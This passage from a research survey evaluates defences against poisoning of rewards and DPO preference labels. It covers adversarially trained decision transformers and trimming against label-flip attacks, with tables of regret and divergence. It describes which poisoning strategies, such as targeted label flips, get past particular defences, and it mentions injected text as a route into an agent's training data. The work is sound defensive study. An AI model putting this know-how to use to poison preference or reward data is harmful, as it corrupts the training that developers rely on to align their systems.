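| Same transformer, no training against attackers | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Without an attack, AT-DPT performed slightly worse in these bandits, with regret rising from 11.5 to 13.0. The loss was larger in a grid task with two goals, where the average reward without an attack fell from 306.8 to 267.4. When an attacker was trained against each learner in the grid task, AT-DPT earned 242.2 and the ordinary transformer earned 143.5.

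The benefit depends on training against the kind of attacker the learner later faces. Against random shifts, AT-DPT did slightly worse than the transformer it started from. Against an attacker that adapted to the learner's past actions, its regret rose to 88.1. A version trained against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but its regret without an attack was 21.3, compared with 13.8 for the version trained against simpler attackers.

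The attack budget was also large. It allowed the attacker to shift all five arms by about 1.3 each on the steps it altered, which is more than the whole range of their means. AT-DPT also had an advantage over the standard algorithms because it had learned what typical tasks look like. Its training requires clean tasks with known best actions. When 30% of the actions given as best were actually second best, its regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without one.

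### Limiting the effect of flipped labels

For preference data, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume the defender knows an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips but not which labels the attacker flipped. Their defence, like their attacks on DPO, relies on the fact that flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of that shift depends on the two answers and not on which one the label favours, so the defender can compute it from data that may be poisoned.

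The defence, called trimming here, discards the $K$ comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect. Among $N$ comparisons, let $\delta(K)$ be the largest effect of any that remain. Whatever $K$ labels the attacker flips, the average gradient then differs from the clean one by at most

$$\text{the effect of discarding clean data} \; + \; \frac{K\,\delta(K)}{N-K} .$$

In the four-comparison example with $K = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, trimming removes the fourth comparison, so a single flip can then shift the average gradient by $1/3$ instead of $1/2$. The defender has removed the comparison that set the minimum but has also lost its information, which checking the label would have kept.

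In the main experiment, they flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training labels from the Stanford Human Preferences data set. The table shows how far each trained policy was from one trained on clean labels. The distance is a standard divergence between probabilities over 100 candidate answers, where zero means no difference. The penalty in two rows pulls the policy towards the reference policy.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target policy |
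|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The first column gives the clean cost when the defender prepares for 48,000 flips and there are none. The 0.080 is inferred from the column for flips with the largest effect, where trimming removes every flipped label and leaves the same data. A softer version that reduces the weight of high-effect comparisons instead of discarding them had a clean cost of 0.007, but protected less against the flips with the largest effect, at 0.064.

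Trimming alone made the targeted attack more damaging. It discarded only 42% of the flipped labels, along with clean comparisons that would have counteracted the attack. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the penalty, which reduces the distance from 0.289 to 0.130 without trimming.

An existing method that corrects for random labelling errors did best against random flips, at 0.010, but did far worse than ordinary DPO against the targeted attack, at 1.079. A developer who tested it only with random flips would have missed this weakness.

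The defence can also do more harm than the attack. In smaller tests on three data sets, the greedy attack flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels. At 20% and above, trimming with the penalty kept the policy closer to the clean one than ordinary DPO did. At 5%, it left the policy about twice as far from the clean one as ordinary DPO did, or more. Whether to use the defence should therefore depend on how many labels an attacker could plausibly flip.

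Choosing $K$ is difficult for the same reason. Yang and colleagues tried picking the value that brought the policy closest to the clean one, but a real defender would have no clean policy to compare against. Even then, only 15 of the 36 chosen values met the guarantee's requirement that $K$ be at least the true number of flips. The guarantee also covers only log-linear policies and flips that the attacker fixes before training. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most certificates against poisoning assume such a static attacker, although a system that learns from feedback online lets attackers watch and respond.

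### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies measured how often anyone poisons rewards or feedback in a working product. Banihashem and colleagues tested their defence in small simulated environments, AT-DPT was tested on simulated bandits, grids and rooms, and Yang and colleagues themselves flipped the labels in public data sets. Yang and colleagues describe their 30% flip rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

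The work on AT-DPT cites demonstrations that outsiders can plant text in a language model's context through external tools or retrieved documents, which is the closest it comes to practice. These demonstrations show that an attacker could reach the data an agent learns from, but not that anyone has used this access to poison rewards.

An assessor therefore cannot take a realistic attack budget from these experiments. The system's own records are a better source, because they can show who has write access to the reward log, how many labels each annotator supplies and how often a second reviewer disagrees.
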